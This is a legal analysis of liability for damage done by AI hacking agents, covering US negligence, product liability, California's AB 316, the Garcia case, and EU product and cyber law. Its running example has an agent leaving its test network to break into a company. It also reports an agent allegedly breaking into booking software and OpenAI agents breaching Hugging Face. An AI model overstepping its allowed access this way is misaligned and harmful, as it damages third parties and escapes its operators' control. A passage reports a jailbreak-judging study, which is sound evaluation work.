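If the customer meant to test its own network and carelessly left the system free to reach other addresses, breach would be easy to show. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a $5,000 sandbox would have removed a 1% chance of a $20 million loss, the customer was careless under this formula not to use it, because the expected loss was $200,000.

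Damage is harder to establish. Courts often reject negligence claims from strangers whose loss is purely financial, with no injury to a person or property. The company would argue that destroyed data is damaged property, but courts have disagreed with each other about that. The same problem arises in a negligence or product liability claim against the developer or the scaffold builder.

If the customer attacked on purpose, the company has better claims. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, lets victims of intentional unauthorised access sue for certain losses. The difficulty then is finding the attacker and collecting the money.

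### California's ban on blaming the AI

A careless customer might argue that it never told the agent to attack anyone. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a small Australian case of this kind. A user wanted a place in a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits this argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The rule changed little in practice. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defense, according to its bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee's example of a failed attempt was Air Canada, which called its chatbot a "separate legal entity"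 after the chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

Under AB 316, the victim must still prove every element of a claim. The final text expressly allows the defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, which business groups had worried the bill would exclude.

The customer therefore can't argue that the agent is to blame because it acted on its own. But the customer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent leaving the test network, or that the scaffold's default settings were at fault. Much the same facts could support the banned argument and the permitted one about foreseeability, so judges will have to decide how to distinguish them.

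AB 316 also may not apply to every scaffold builder. A firm that sells a scaffold with a model inside has developed an AI system, but a volunteer who publishes only the scaffold may not have, because the law's definition of AI, like the EU's, doesn't clearly cover a scaffold without a model. The volunteer would gain little if AB 316 didn't apply, because the defense it bans has rarely been useful.

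### Suing the scaffold builder

Suppose a firm sells the scaffold. The company could sue it for negligence, especially if the firm knew about the 80% score and sold the scaffold without any limits on targets. It could also try product liability, under which the seller of a defective product can be liable to people the product injures, in some cases even if the seller took reasonable care. Courts recognise three types of defect:

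- **Manufacturing defect**: one copy departs from the intended design. A corrupted download might lack the step that asks for a person's approval.
- **Design defect**: every copy is unreasonably dangerous. The scaffold might let an agent attack any address when it could easily have required a list of approved targets.
- **Warning defect**: the seller did not warn of a danger that users would not recognise for themselves.

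The victim need not have bought the product. Florida's Supreme Court, for example, has extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders, and a company that a hacking agent attacks over the internet is arguably one.

Courts have not settled whether software is a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a case about a chatbot app, describes the split. One California court considered Facebook closer to a service, while another found that functions of social media platforms were similar enough to physical goods to support a product liability claim. Courts generally agree that ideas and words are not products. The judge in *Garcia* therefore treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of an age check, and not where they concerned the ideas its characters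 expressed.

A claim about a break-in should fit this distinction fairly well, since it concerns commands the system ran, not anything it expressed. A scaffold that customers download looks more like a product than a model they reach over the internet does, because a developer could call the model a service. But these are predictions, and another state's courts could disagree with the Florida judge.

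### Warning about someone else's part

The scaffold firm might reply that its software is harmless without a model, and that it did not make the model. Manufacturers of ship equipment used a similar defense in the Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). They had sold the Navy pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation to work as intended. They delivered much of the equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued the manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger.

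By six votes to three, the court agreed with the families that a manufacturer can't escape merely because someone else added the dangerous part. But it rejected the lower court's broader rule, which could make a manufacturer liable for any part that someone might foreseeably combine with its product. It held that a manufacturer must warn if three conditions are met:

1. Its product requires the part.
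2. It knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses.
3. It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

This test is harder on the scaffold builder than on the developer:

| Condition | Hacking scaffold | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Requires the other part | Yes, it is useless without a model | No, it works in chat and in many other scaffolds |
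| Likely danger in intended use | Probably, if the firm knows the 80% score | Unclear, since most intended uses are harmless |
| Users unaware of the danger | They know it can break in, but perhaps not that it may leave the test network | They may not know what a new scaffold will add |

The developer could foresee that someone would build a better scaffold, but foreseeability alone is not enough to make it liable under this rule. The developer's position would be weaker if it had directed customers to use this scaffold.

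The US Supreme Court limited the rule to maritime cases, so it doesn't bind a state court hearing the running example. The dissenting judges preferred the traditional rule, under which a manufacturer must warn only about its own product. They quoted *O'Neil v. Crane Co.*, a 2012 California Supreme Court decision that generally follows the traditional rule but makes exceptions if the defendant's own product contributed substantially to the harm or if the defendant helped create a harmful combination. The scaffold and the model each carried out much of the break-in, so neither company could count on *O'Neil* to protect it.

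Even if the scaffold firm had a duty to warn, the company must show that a warning would have prevented the harm. A careless customer might have read the warning and confined the agent to a sandbox, but a criminal would have ignored it.

### The unpaid scaffold builder

Strict product liability applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products, so a volunteer who gives a scaffold away probably could not face a product claim. Offering a free download doesn't by itself take a company out of that group, so OpenAI and Google could face product claims over Codex and Gemini CLI.

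The company could still sue the volunteer for negligence. A disclaimer in an open-source license might stop the customer from suing, but the harmed company never accepted the license. The volunteer could reply that the code has many lawful uses and that the volunteer had no control over the customer. Some federal courts have treated source code as speech, which could give the volunteer a constitutional defense.

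The volunteer's knowledge would matter a lot. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from Harvard researchers to sort AI systems by their danger and by whether anyone can be held responsible for them. When thousands of people copy and modify an open-source model, responsibility is diffuse, but its creator could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. The same reasoning would distinguish a general coding scaffold from one like ARTEX. A victim of ARTEX would want to know when its programmer learned of the attacks and why the code stayed online until October. Even a victim who won would be unlikely to collect $20 million from a volunteer.

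### Suing the developer

The developer has a defense called the component parts doctrine. The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) adopted the version in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law. The maker of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
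- The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

In *Davis*, a metal press crushed a factory worker's hand. The press had a light beam that stopped the machinery if anything crossed it, but the factory's layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the beam had to be off for the line to run. A federal trial court ruled for the press's maker because the press was safe when it left the maker and the factory had switched off the safety device. The doctrine spares suppliers from having to inspect machines that other companies design.

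A developer would compare its model to the press, arguing that it sold a general-purpose component and that a firm it had never worked with built the scaffold. In California, the developer would have to prove that an exception applies, according to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025). The instruction quotes a court's reasoning that suppliers of versatile goods like chains and valves can't become experts in everything people make from them.

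Whether the developer substantially participated depends on how closely it worked with the scaffold firm. Training a special version of the model for the scaffold, or helping redesign the scaffold around the model, would probably count. Technical advice is not enough by itself, so publishing instructions and answering support questions would probably not count. If the scaffold came from a stranger, as in the running example, this exception almost certainly does not apply.

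The company has a better argument in California. Courts there apply the doctrine when manufacturing changes a component into part of a different product. The doctrine does not protect a supplier if the component itself causes injury when used as the supplier intended. A scaffold leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a developer that advertises its model for use in agents intends people to put it in scaffolds. The company could therefore argue that the model does not count as a component. The developer would reply that the complete hacking system is a different product from the model, and that it never intended anyone to attack a stranger's network.

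### When a general-purpose model is defective

If the component parts doctrine applies and the developer did not help with the integration, the company must show that the model itself was defective. Skill at hacking is probably not a defect, because the same skill is useful for finding and repairing flaws. In *Kellar v. Inductotherm*, a Tennessee case discussed in *Davis*, a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. The court found that the furnace was not defective merely because it failed to protect him from a pit his employer had built. A developer could similarly argue that its model isn't defective just because it doesn't protect people from someone else's scaffold.

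A missing safeguard is a more promising basis for a claim. California juries can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, the company suing might propose a classifier that blocks requests for cyberattacks. The developer would respond that classifiers also block harmless coding requests, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

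If the weights are open, the company would have trouble showing that a safeguard would have helped, because the customer could have removed it. The company would have to argue that the developer should not have published the weights, and courts are reluctant to condemn a whole category of product.

Testing a model in a plain scaffold may show that the developer was negligent, though it is not a defect in the model. The developer's own safety policy could be evidence of what reasonable care requires, particularly if the developer promised in it to test with the best scaffolds available. The company that suffered the break-in must then prove that better testing would have prevented it, by showing that a realistic test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have added a safeguard or delayed the release, and that the customer could not have done the same damage with another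 model.

Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed by Axios in August 2026, expects courts to require proof of negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence claims can push companies towards better controls, as they have in computer security, though it is hard to prove a breach of duty while norms about reasonable AI safety are still forming. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

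The developer has a further defense against a claim that it failed to warn. Under the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a supplier can rely on an expert buyer to warn the people who will use the product. California's highest court set out the conditions in *Webb v. Special Electric* in 2016. The supplier must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is, or should be, aware of the specific danger, and it must reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on.

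A scaffold firm that measured 80% knows more about the danger than the developer does, so this defense could work well if the developer sold access to an established firm under a contract. It would be weak if the developer let anonymous users download the weights, because the developer wouldn't know who they were or whether they would warn anyone. The defense also doesn't address a claim that the model's design was defective.

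### Google's part in *Garcia*

*Garcia* is some evidence of how a judge might apply the component parts doctrine to AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models before starting the company.

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the component claim against Google continue. It did so because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had substantially participated in the integration by supplying computing services without which there would have been no product. Her claim would have failed if she had alleged only that the app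 used technology similar to what Google had made public.

The order is weak support for suing an ordinary developer. At that stage the judge had to accept Garcia's allegations as true, so the order decided only that the claim could proceed. Google denied the allegations and told Law360 that it had not created "any component part" of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). The alleged relationship between Google and Character.AI was also unusually close. A developer that sells the same access to everyone has done much less to help build a particular scaffold.

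The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, as reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury had heard the component claim, and no higher court had reviewed it. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas.

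### Careless customers and criminals

Both the developer and the scaffold firm will argue that the customer's act was a superseding cause, which would relieve them of liability. Courts consider how foreseeable the act was and whether it was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a security firm that forgets to lock a warehouse can't escape liability by blaming the thief, because theft is the danger it was supposed to guard against.

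If the customer was careless, this defense will usually fail. People often set software up badly, and a firm that sells a hacking scaffold should expect some customers to leave the agent able to go beyond its intended targets. The firm would have a better case if the customer had deliberately turned off a safety feature, much as the factory in *Davis* switched off the light beam.

The developer has a much stronger defense when the customer is a criminal, because courts are more willing to treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause. A business also generally has no duty to control what third parties do. But the developer would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack. It tested the model for cyberattack skill because it feared this kind of misuse, and it probably banned such attacks in its terms of use.

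How a court treats these arguments may depend on whether the developer could control the risk. In *Garcia*, the judge found that the defendants owed a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. A developer that hosts its model keeps such control after release, so it could be negligent both before and after. One that published the weights has a good defense for its conduct after release, but the company could still argue that publishing them was careless.

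The July break-in at Hugging Face would raise different questions under these rules, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out and no customer was involved. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, which may lead to action under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. OpenAI also faced a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in deaths, mental distress and public danger. Those claims concern OpenAI's own product, so they may be of little help in determining liability for third-party scaffolds.

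### Knowing assistance

The company could also claim that the developer or scaffold firm aided and abetted the attack. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia* that this requires an underlying wrong that the defendant actually knew about and substantially assisted. It isn't enough that the defendant should have known.

A developer may know that a scaffold scores 80% without knowing that a particular customer is attacking a particular company. The developer would face a greater risk of liability if its own staff had identified the attack and left the account open. The judge in *Garcia* cited a case in which a bank's fraud investigator allegedly looked into a fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity. An appeals court held that such allegations could support a finding that the bank knew about the fraud.

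Routine services generally don't count as substantial assistance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided the terrorist group ISIS, which used the same services as everyone else. A developer that offers all customers standard terms would rely on that case, but a builder who customised a hacking scaffold for a client it knew to be a criminal could not. The judge in *Garcia* distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

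This rule could discourage monitoring, since a developer that never looks at its customers' traffic can truthfully say it knew nothing. But a victim has a stronger negligence claim against a host that makes no effort to detect attacks.

### Dividing the $20 million

If several defendants are liable, a jury usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. A defendant may then owe only its own share (several liability) or be made to pay the whole amount (joint and several liability). California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, which include lost money and property. Florida has largely abolished it for negligence.

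Suppose the jury assigns 60% of the fault to the customer, who has no money, 25% to the scaffold firm and 15% to the developer. In the last column, the two solvent companies divide the customer's share in proportion to their own fault, as California courts have allowed.

| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 60% | Nothing (owes $12 million) | Nothing |
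| Scaffold firm | 25% | $5 million | $12.5 million |
| Developer | 15% | $3 million | $7.5 million |
| Total for the company | | $8 million | $20 million |

If a volunteer with no money had written the scaffold, the developer could have to pay the full $20 million in California, despite being only 15% at fault. Victims therefore have a strong reason to sue the developer even when others did more to cause the harm. Smaller AI companies can also run out of money. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

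The harmed company may receive less if it was also careless. If it had left a known flaw unfixed and the jury assigned it 20% of the fault, its award would fall to $16 million.

A jury also needs evidence to set these percentages. Anat Lior, another law professor Axios interviewed, says that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. This inference works less well when several companies' agents contribute to an attack. Srinivasan, in a 2026 commentary on such systems, writes that an agent may choose other companies' agents while it is running, so no person selected the combination. The component parts doctrine assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. Without a record of what passed between the agents, a victim may be unable to prove whose agent caused the harm.

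Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs of every handoff and a standard way to identify each agent's developer. Legislators could also presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. In the running example, that would probably make the scaffold builder the main defendant, because the scaffold assigns tasks to the agents. But the presumption would help the victim only if the scaffold builder had the money to pay.

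## Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, classifies software as a product, a question American courts are still deciding. The manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. This applies both to a model on its developer's servers and to a scaffold that customers download. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, so the company in the running example would recover nothing under the directive.

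The directive covers products that first reach the EU market or enter commercial use there after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May. A 1985 directive still governs older products. If the developer released its model in the summer of 2026 and the new scaffold goes on sale in January 2027, the old rules will apply to the model and the new ones to the scaffold. A later update that substantially modifies the model would bring it under the new rules.

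Member states must also write the directive into their own law by 9 December. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

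### Whose losses count

The directive entitles people to compensation for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves justify a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive won't change that, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for purely financial loss.

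Suppose the harmed company is a private clinic, and the break-in shuts down equipment and injures a patient, whose losses come to €2 million. The patient can claim without having bought or used the AI system. A health insurer that paid the patient's bills could take over the claim. The clinic still can't use the directive to recover its own $20 million.

The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts a scaffold on a public website is therefore not liable under it, even if a firm builds the scaffold into a product it sells. In that case, the firm is liable for the scaffold's defects. The original ARTEX was probably exempt, but a paid edition such as ARTEX PRO would not be if someone sold it in the EU. OpenAI and Google give away Codex and Gemini CLI, but probably as part of their business, so the exemption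 is unlikely to cover them. The same argument could apply to a company that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

A developer would struggle to argue that a file of weights is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The European Union lists AI systems among its examples of software and notes that software can cause damage "through its execution", which is how a model causes harm.

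### When a model is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. If a developer sells a model for use in agents, those products include scaffolds, so the developer can't confine the inquiry to the plain scaffold in which it measured 35%. Thorough testing is no defence if the model is defective, though poor testing alone doesn't make it defective.

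The hardest question is whether helping with a cyberattack counts as a defect. The European Union, in explaining one of the directive's rules of proof, limits reasonably foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That covers a customer who tests its own network and carelessly lets the agent reach the clinic, but not a criminal. The patient could argue that the public is entitled to expect a powerful model to have safeguards against criminals. No court has ruled on this under the new directive.

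If the court does find a defect, the criminal's part in the attack won't reduce the manufacturer's liability. This is a big difference from American law, where a developer could argue that the crime was a superseding cause. The EU illustrates its rule with the example of an outsider who exploits a security flaw in a product. If the attack used a flaw in the clinic's software, the patient may therefore have an easier claim against the maker of that software than against the developer of the model.

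A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software still within its control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that hosts its model could add a filter once the 80% score became public, so it would struggle to argue that the danger appeared too late. A developer that published the weights could release a safer version but couldn't make anyone install it. The directive's recitals (its explanatory preamble) excuse manufacturers when they can't control installation.

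The developer could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and for a hosted model the relevant period continues after release. The defence would fail if the better scaffold became public and the developer left the model unchanged. Member states can opt out of this defence, as Finland has long done.

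### Components and control

A component is anything "integrated into, or inter-connected with" a product, including some digital services. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, or consents to someone else doing so, both the manufacturer and the component's maker are liable. Liability therefore depends on who combined the model and scaffold.

| Arrangement | Scaffold builder | Developer |
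|---|---|---|
| A firm sells a scaffold with a model built in | Liable for defects in the whole system, including the model | Liable if a defect in the model made the system defective |
| A firm sells a scaffold and the customer connects a model | Liable for the scaffold, and for the model only if it presented the model as part of its product | Liable for defects in the model |
| A volunteer gives the scaffold away | Exempt | Liable for defects in the model |
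| A business writes a scaffold for its own use | Liable as the system's manufacturer | Liable if a defect in the model made the system defective |

In the second arrangement, the scaffold firm doesn't become liable for the model merely by making the connection possible or recommending certain brands. It might if it advertised the model as part of the product. In the European Union's example, a maker that presents a television as including a video app is liable if the app is defective, even if the buyer has to download it from another company. The rule on consent also protects developers, since offering a general way to connect to a model doesn't make the developer responsible for every scaffold that uses it.

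A component maker has a further defence if it can prove that the defect comes from the larger product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. This resembles the American component parts doctrine. A model developer would argue that the defect came from the scaffold's design if the scaffold let the agent attack any address, but the defence would probably fail if the model ignored a list of approved targets that the scaffold had given it. Only component makers can use this defence, so a developer sued over the model as a standalone product would have to contest the defect or use another defence.

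When several companies are liable, the patient can collect the full €2 million from any of them. Neither the customer's carelessness nor the clinic's reduces that sum. If the developer pays everything and a national court puts its share at a quarter, the developer could recover €1.5 million from the scaffold firm, provided that firm has the money. Contracts can shift these costs between companies but can't reduce what the patient receives. A company that builds a small firm's software into its product may also agree in advance not to recover from that firm.

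### Whether a scaffold modifies the model

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law may define what is substantial. Where it doesn't, a modification must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
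- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

A scaffold leaves the model itself unchanged, even when lifting it from 35% to 80% seems to change its performance and increase the risk. The developer may be running the same model for thousands of other customers at the same time. Because the model is connected to the scaffold, the definition of a component describes the arrangement better than treating the scaffold as a change to the model. On that reading, the scaffold firm has made a new product that contains the model.

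Whether the scaffold firm counts as a modifier or as the manufacturer of a new product matters most to the firm itself. A modifier could avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part its modification didn't affect, such as a missing safeguard in the model, but the manufacturer of a new product would be liable for a defective model it had built in. The model's developer has less at stake because in either case it would try to prove that the defect came from the scaffold firm's work.

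If a scaffold counts as a modification, the condition about foresight could also favor careless developers. A developer that ignored scaffolds could pass liability to the scaffold builder more easily than one that assessed its model carefully and foresaw better scaffolds, because adding a foreseen scaffold might not be a substantial modification. Treating the system as a new product avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer that reading.

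Further training is a clearer case of modification, because it changes the weights. A firm that trains an open-weights model to stop refusing requests and sells the result could become its manufacturer under Article 8(2). The directive has no equivalent of the AI Act's one-third rule, so it doesn't matter how little computing power the training used.

### Evidence held by several companies

The patient would need records from several companies, because the developer, the scaffold firm and the customer each see a different part of what the system does. One company's records alone may not show why the agent reached the clinic.

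Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets, but they can require a company to compile its records into a form others can understand. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The patient must also disclose relevant evidence if a defendant shows that it needs the evidence to answer the claim. But the European Union leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the scaffold firm may therefore be unable to get the developer's records, which is a strong reason to sue both.

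A company also can't disclose logs it never kept. If the law required the product to keep them, the court will presume a defect. Otherwise, a company might be tempted to record as little as possible, though it would then have less evidence in its defence.

The court must also presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut this presumption. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this rule, which may conflict with the directive's ban on national variations.

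Even this presumption may not help if the scaffold and model were supplied separately. If the evidence suggests that the fault is equally likely to lie in either one, the patient may be unable to show that either was likely to be defective. A patient suing a firm that sold the two together needs to show only that the whole system was defective.

### Checking components under the Cyber Resilience Act

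Product liability compensates people after harm. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets EU security rules for software and connected devices, will also require a scaffold firm to check its components in advance. Under Article 13(5), a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it integrates third-party components, including free software from volunteers, so that they don't compromise the product's security. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer might check a component's update history, search public databases of known flaws, or run its own security tests. If the manufacturer finds a flaw, it must deal with the flaw and tell whoever maintains the component.

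These duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. The duty to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. It also covers older products. Fines for breaking any of these duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

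The scaffold firm's due diligence would probably not uncover the 80% score, because the firm only has to check whether the model makes the firm's own product insecure. It might uncover the problem that Bai and colleagues measured, that the same model was much easier to hijack in some scaffolds than in others. Article 13(5) requires the scaffold firm to check the model, but doesn't require the developer to check the scaffolds that others put around it.

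The duty is clearest when the firm ships a model's weights inside its product. A hosted model is harder to classify. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the Commission's guidance counts remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed and developed it or was responsible for that work. A model that another company trained and hosts probably doesn't count as part of the product.

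The court also presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of harm the patient suffered. A patient could use this presumption if an outsider hijacked the agent through an unlawful security weakness in the scaffold, but not if the customer used a secure scaffold to attack the clinic.

### What national fault law must decide

To recover its $20 million, the clinic must rely on national law, usually that of the country where the damage occurred, and will normally have to prove that someone was at fault. The EU had planned to make such claims easier. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes a September 2022 proposal that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it.

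In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew it that October. The clinic would have benefited from the proposal's presumption but probably not from its disclosure rule, because the AI Act doesn't list hacking as high-risk. A study for the Parliament had recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI.

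National courts must now decide whether a developer was careless to test only in a plain scaffold, and whether a scaffold firm that sold a system scoring 80% was careless not to limit the system's targets. They may look to the AI Act or a company's own safety policy for the standard of care. Liability also depends on the type of loss. French fault law can cover purely financial loss, but Germany's main rule protects listed rights such as property, so a German clinic would have to argue that destroying its data damaged its property.

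Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to bring back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said the AI Act was enough. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted the law to also cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed debate to incidents in which agents cause harm before commercial release. The new product liability rules may not cover such cases, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

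## Who should bear the duty

Existing law in Europe and the United States leaves much of the running example undecided, so legislators and judges have to choose whose duties to extend. There are arguments for placing the duty on each of the three parties and for dividing it among them, but they don't all concern the same duty. Riegler and colleagues want the scaffold builder to assess the system, while the law professor Gabriel Weil wants the developer to pay for harm.

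### The scaffold builder

Riegler and colleagues argue from control and foresight:

1. A dangerous capability can belong to a whole system, so tests of the model alone can miss it.
2. The duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do.
3. The scaffold builder chooses the tools, prompts and other parts that turn a model into a system, and is often the first to see how well the system works.
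4. The scaffold builder should therefore have the duty to assess the system.

The principle that duty should follow control draws on work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) on the problem of many hands in algorithmic supply chains. They conclude that accountability should follow factual control, whatever the contracts say. They also describe an "accountability horizon": each company sees the companies it deals with directly and little beyond them. In the running example, the developer sees an account and its requests, the scaffold firm sees a buyer, and the customer sees a finished product. No one has both the knowledge and the control needed to keep the whole system within the rules.

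Riegler and colleagues apply this principle only to the duty to assess, not to who should pay. The duty would bind people who report capability figures or rely on them, such as evaluators, firms that build products on models, and staff who test software before an organisation buys it. It is meant to make the figures trustworthy, because governments and buyers use them to decide which models to restrict or buy.

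Another of their experiments shows how misleading such figures can be. Five small models generated 225 attacks on each of two larger ones, asking for things like instructions for explosives. AI judges counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, and 60.9% of those on GPT-4o. One of the researchers then read every response the judges had counted and found that Claude had given usable harmful content in none of the 225 attacks, while GPT-4o had given it in 45.8%. An organisation that used the judges' figures to reject any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both without learning of this difference. Only one person read the responses, but three automated graders using a published rubric also found a large gap.

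Many scaffold builders would struggle to carry out an assessment. A volunteer may have no money for tests and no access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. An anonymous programmer is hard to hold to any duty, and an attacker will ignore it, as Riegler and colleagues concede. Their proposal is narrow enough to spare many volunteers, since someone who posts code without reporting or relying on a score may have no duty. But a builder could then avoid the duty by not measuring anything, and in the running example nobody would learn of the 80%.

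Builders also have difficulty assessing scaffolds that accept any model. A scaffold that supports 20 models creates 20 systems to assess, and each new model adds another. The builder can foresee what its own tools do, but not what next year's model will do with them, just as a developer can't foresee next year's scaffolds. A workable duty might cover only the models that the builder includes or recommends. That seems reasonable for a firm with customers and income, but a clear warning in the documentation may be the most that the law can fairly require of a volunteer.

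### The developer

The case for making the developer pay runs as follows:

1. A developer that releases a powerful model exposes strangers to a risk and profits from doing so.
2. The developer knows the model best, and can test it, delay it or keep it on its own servers before anyone else has it.
3. Victims often can't prove carelessness, because the evidence is inside the company and there are few settled standards for careful development.
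4. The developer should therefore pay for harm that its model causes, even if it took reasonable care.

Weil defends this rule, called strict liability, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in 2027). Weil would have courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Blasting with explosives is already in that category, so a demolition company pays for the damage it does even if it was careful.

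Weil would add punitive damages because some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $100 million, so it has too little reason to be careful. If the same carelessness also has a 10% chance of causing a much smaller accident, a court could make up the $900 million difference by adding $9 billion in punitive damages for that accident.

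A developer can't control what other people build around its model, so under strict liability it would pay for harm caused by choices it never made. Weil's supporters can reply that the developer doesn't need to predict each scaffold. It can treat the risk as a cost of doing business and raise its prices, buy insurance, restrict the riskiest uses or keep the weights private. This reply works better for hosted models than for open weights, because a developer that gives a model away may earn little from it and can't restrict its use.

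Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence as the main rule, partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. Suppose a model would produce $100 million in benefits, including $20 million for the developer, and cause $30 million in harm. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it wouldn't release it, even though society would gain $70 million. Under negligence the developer would pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The victims would bear the rest of the cost of a model that mostly benefits other people, which many will find unfair.

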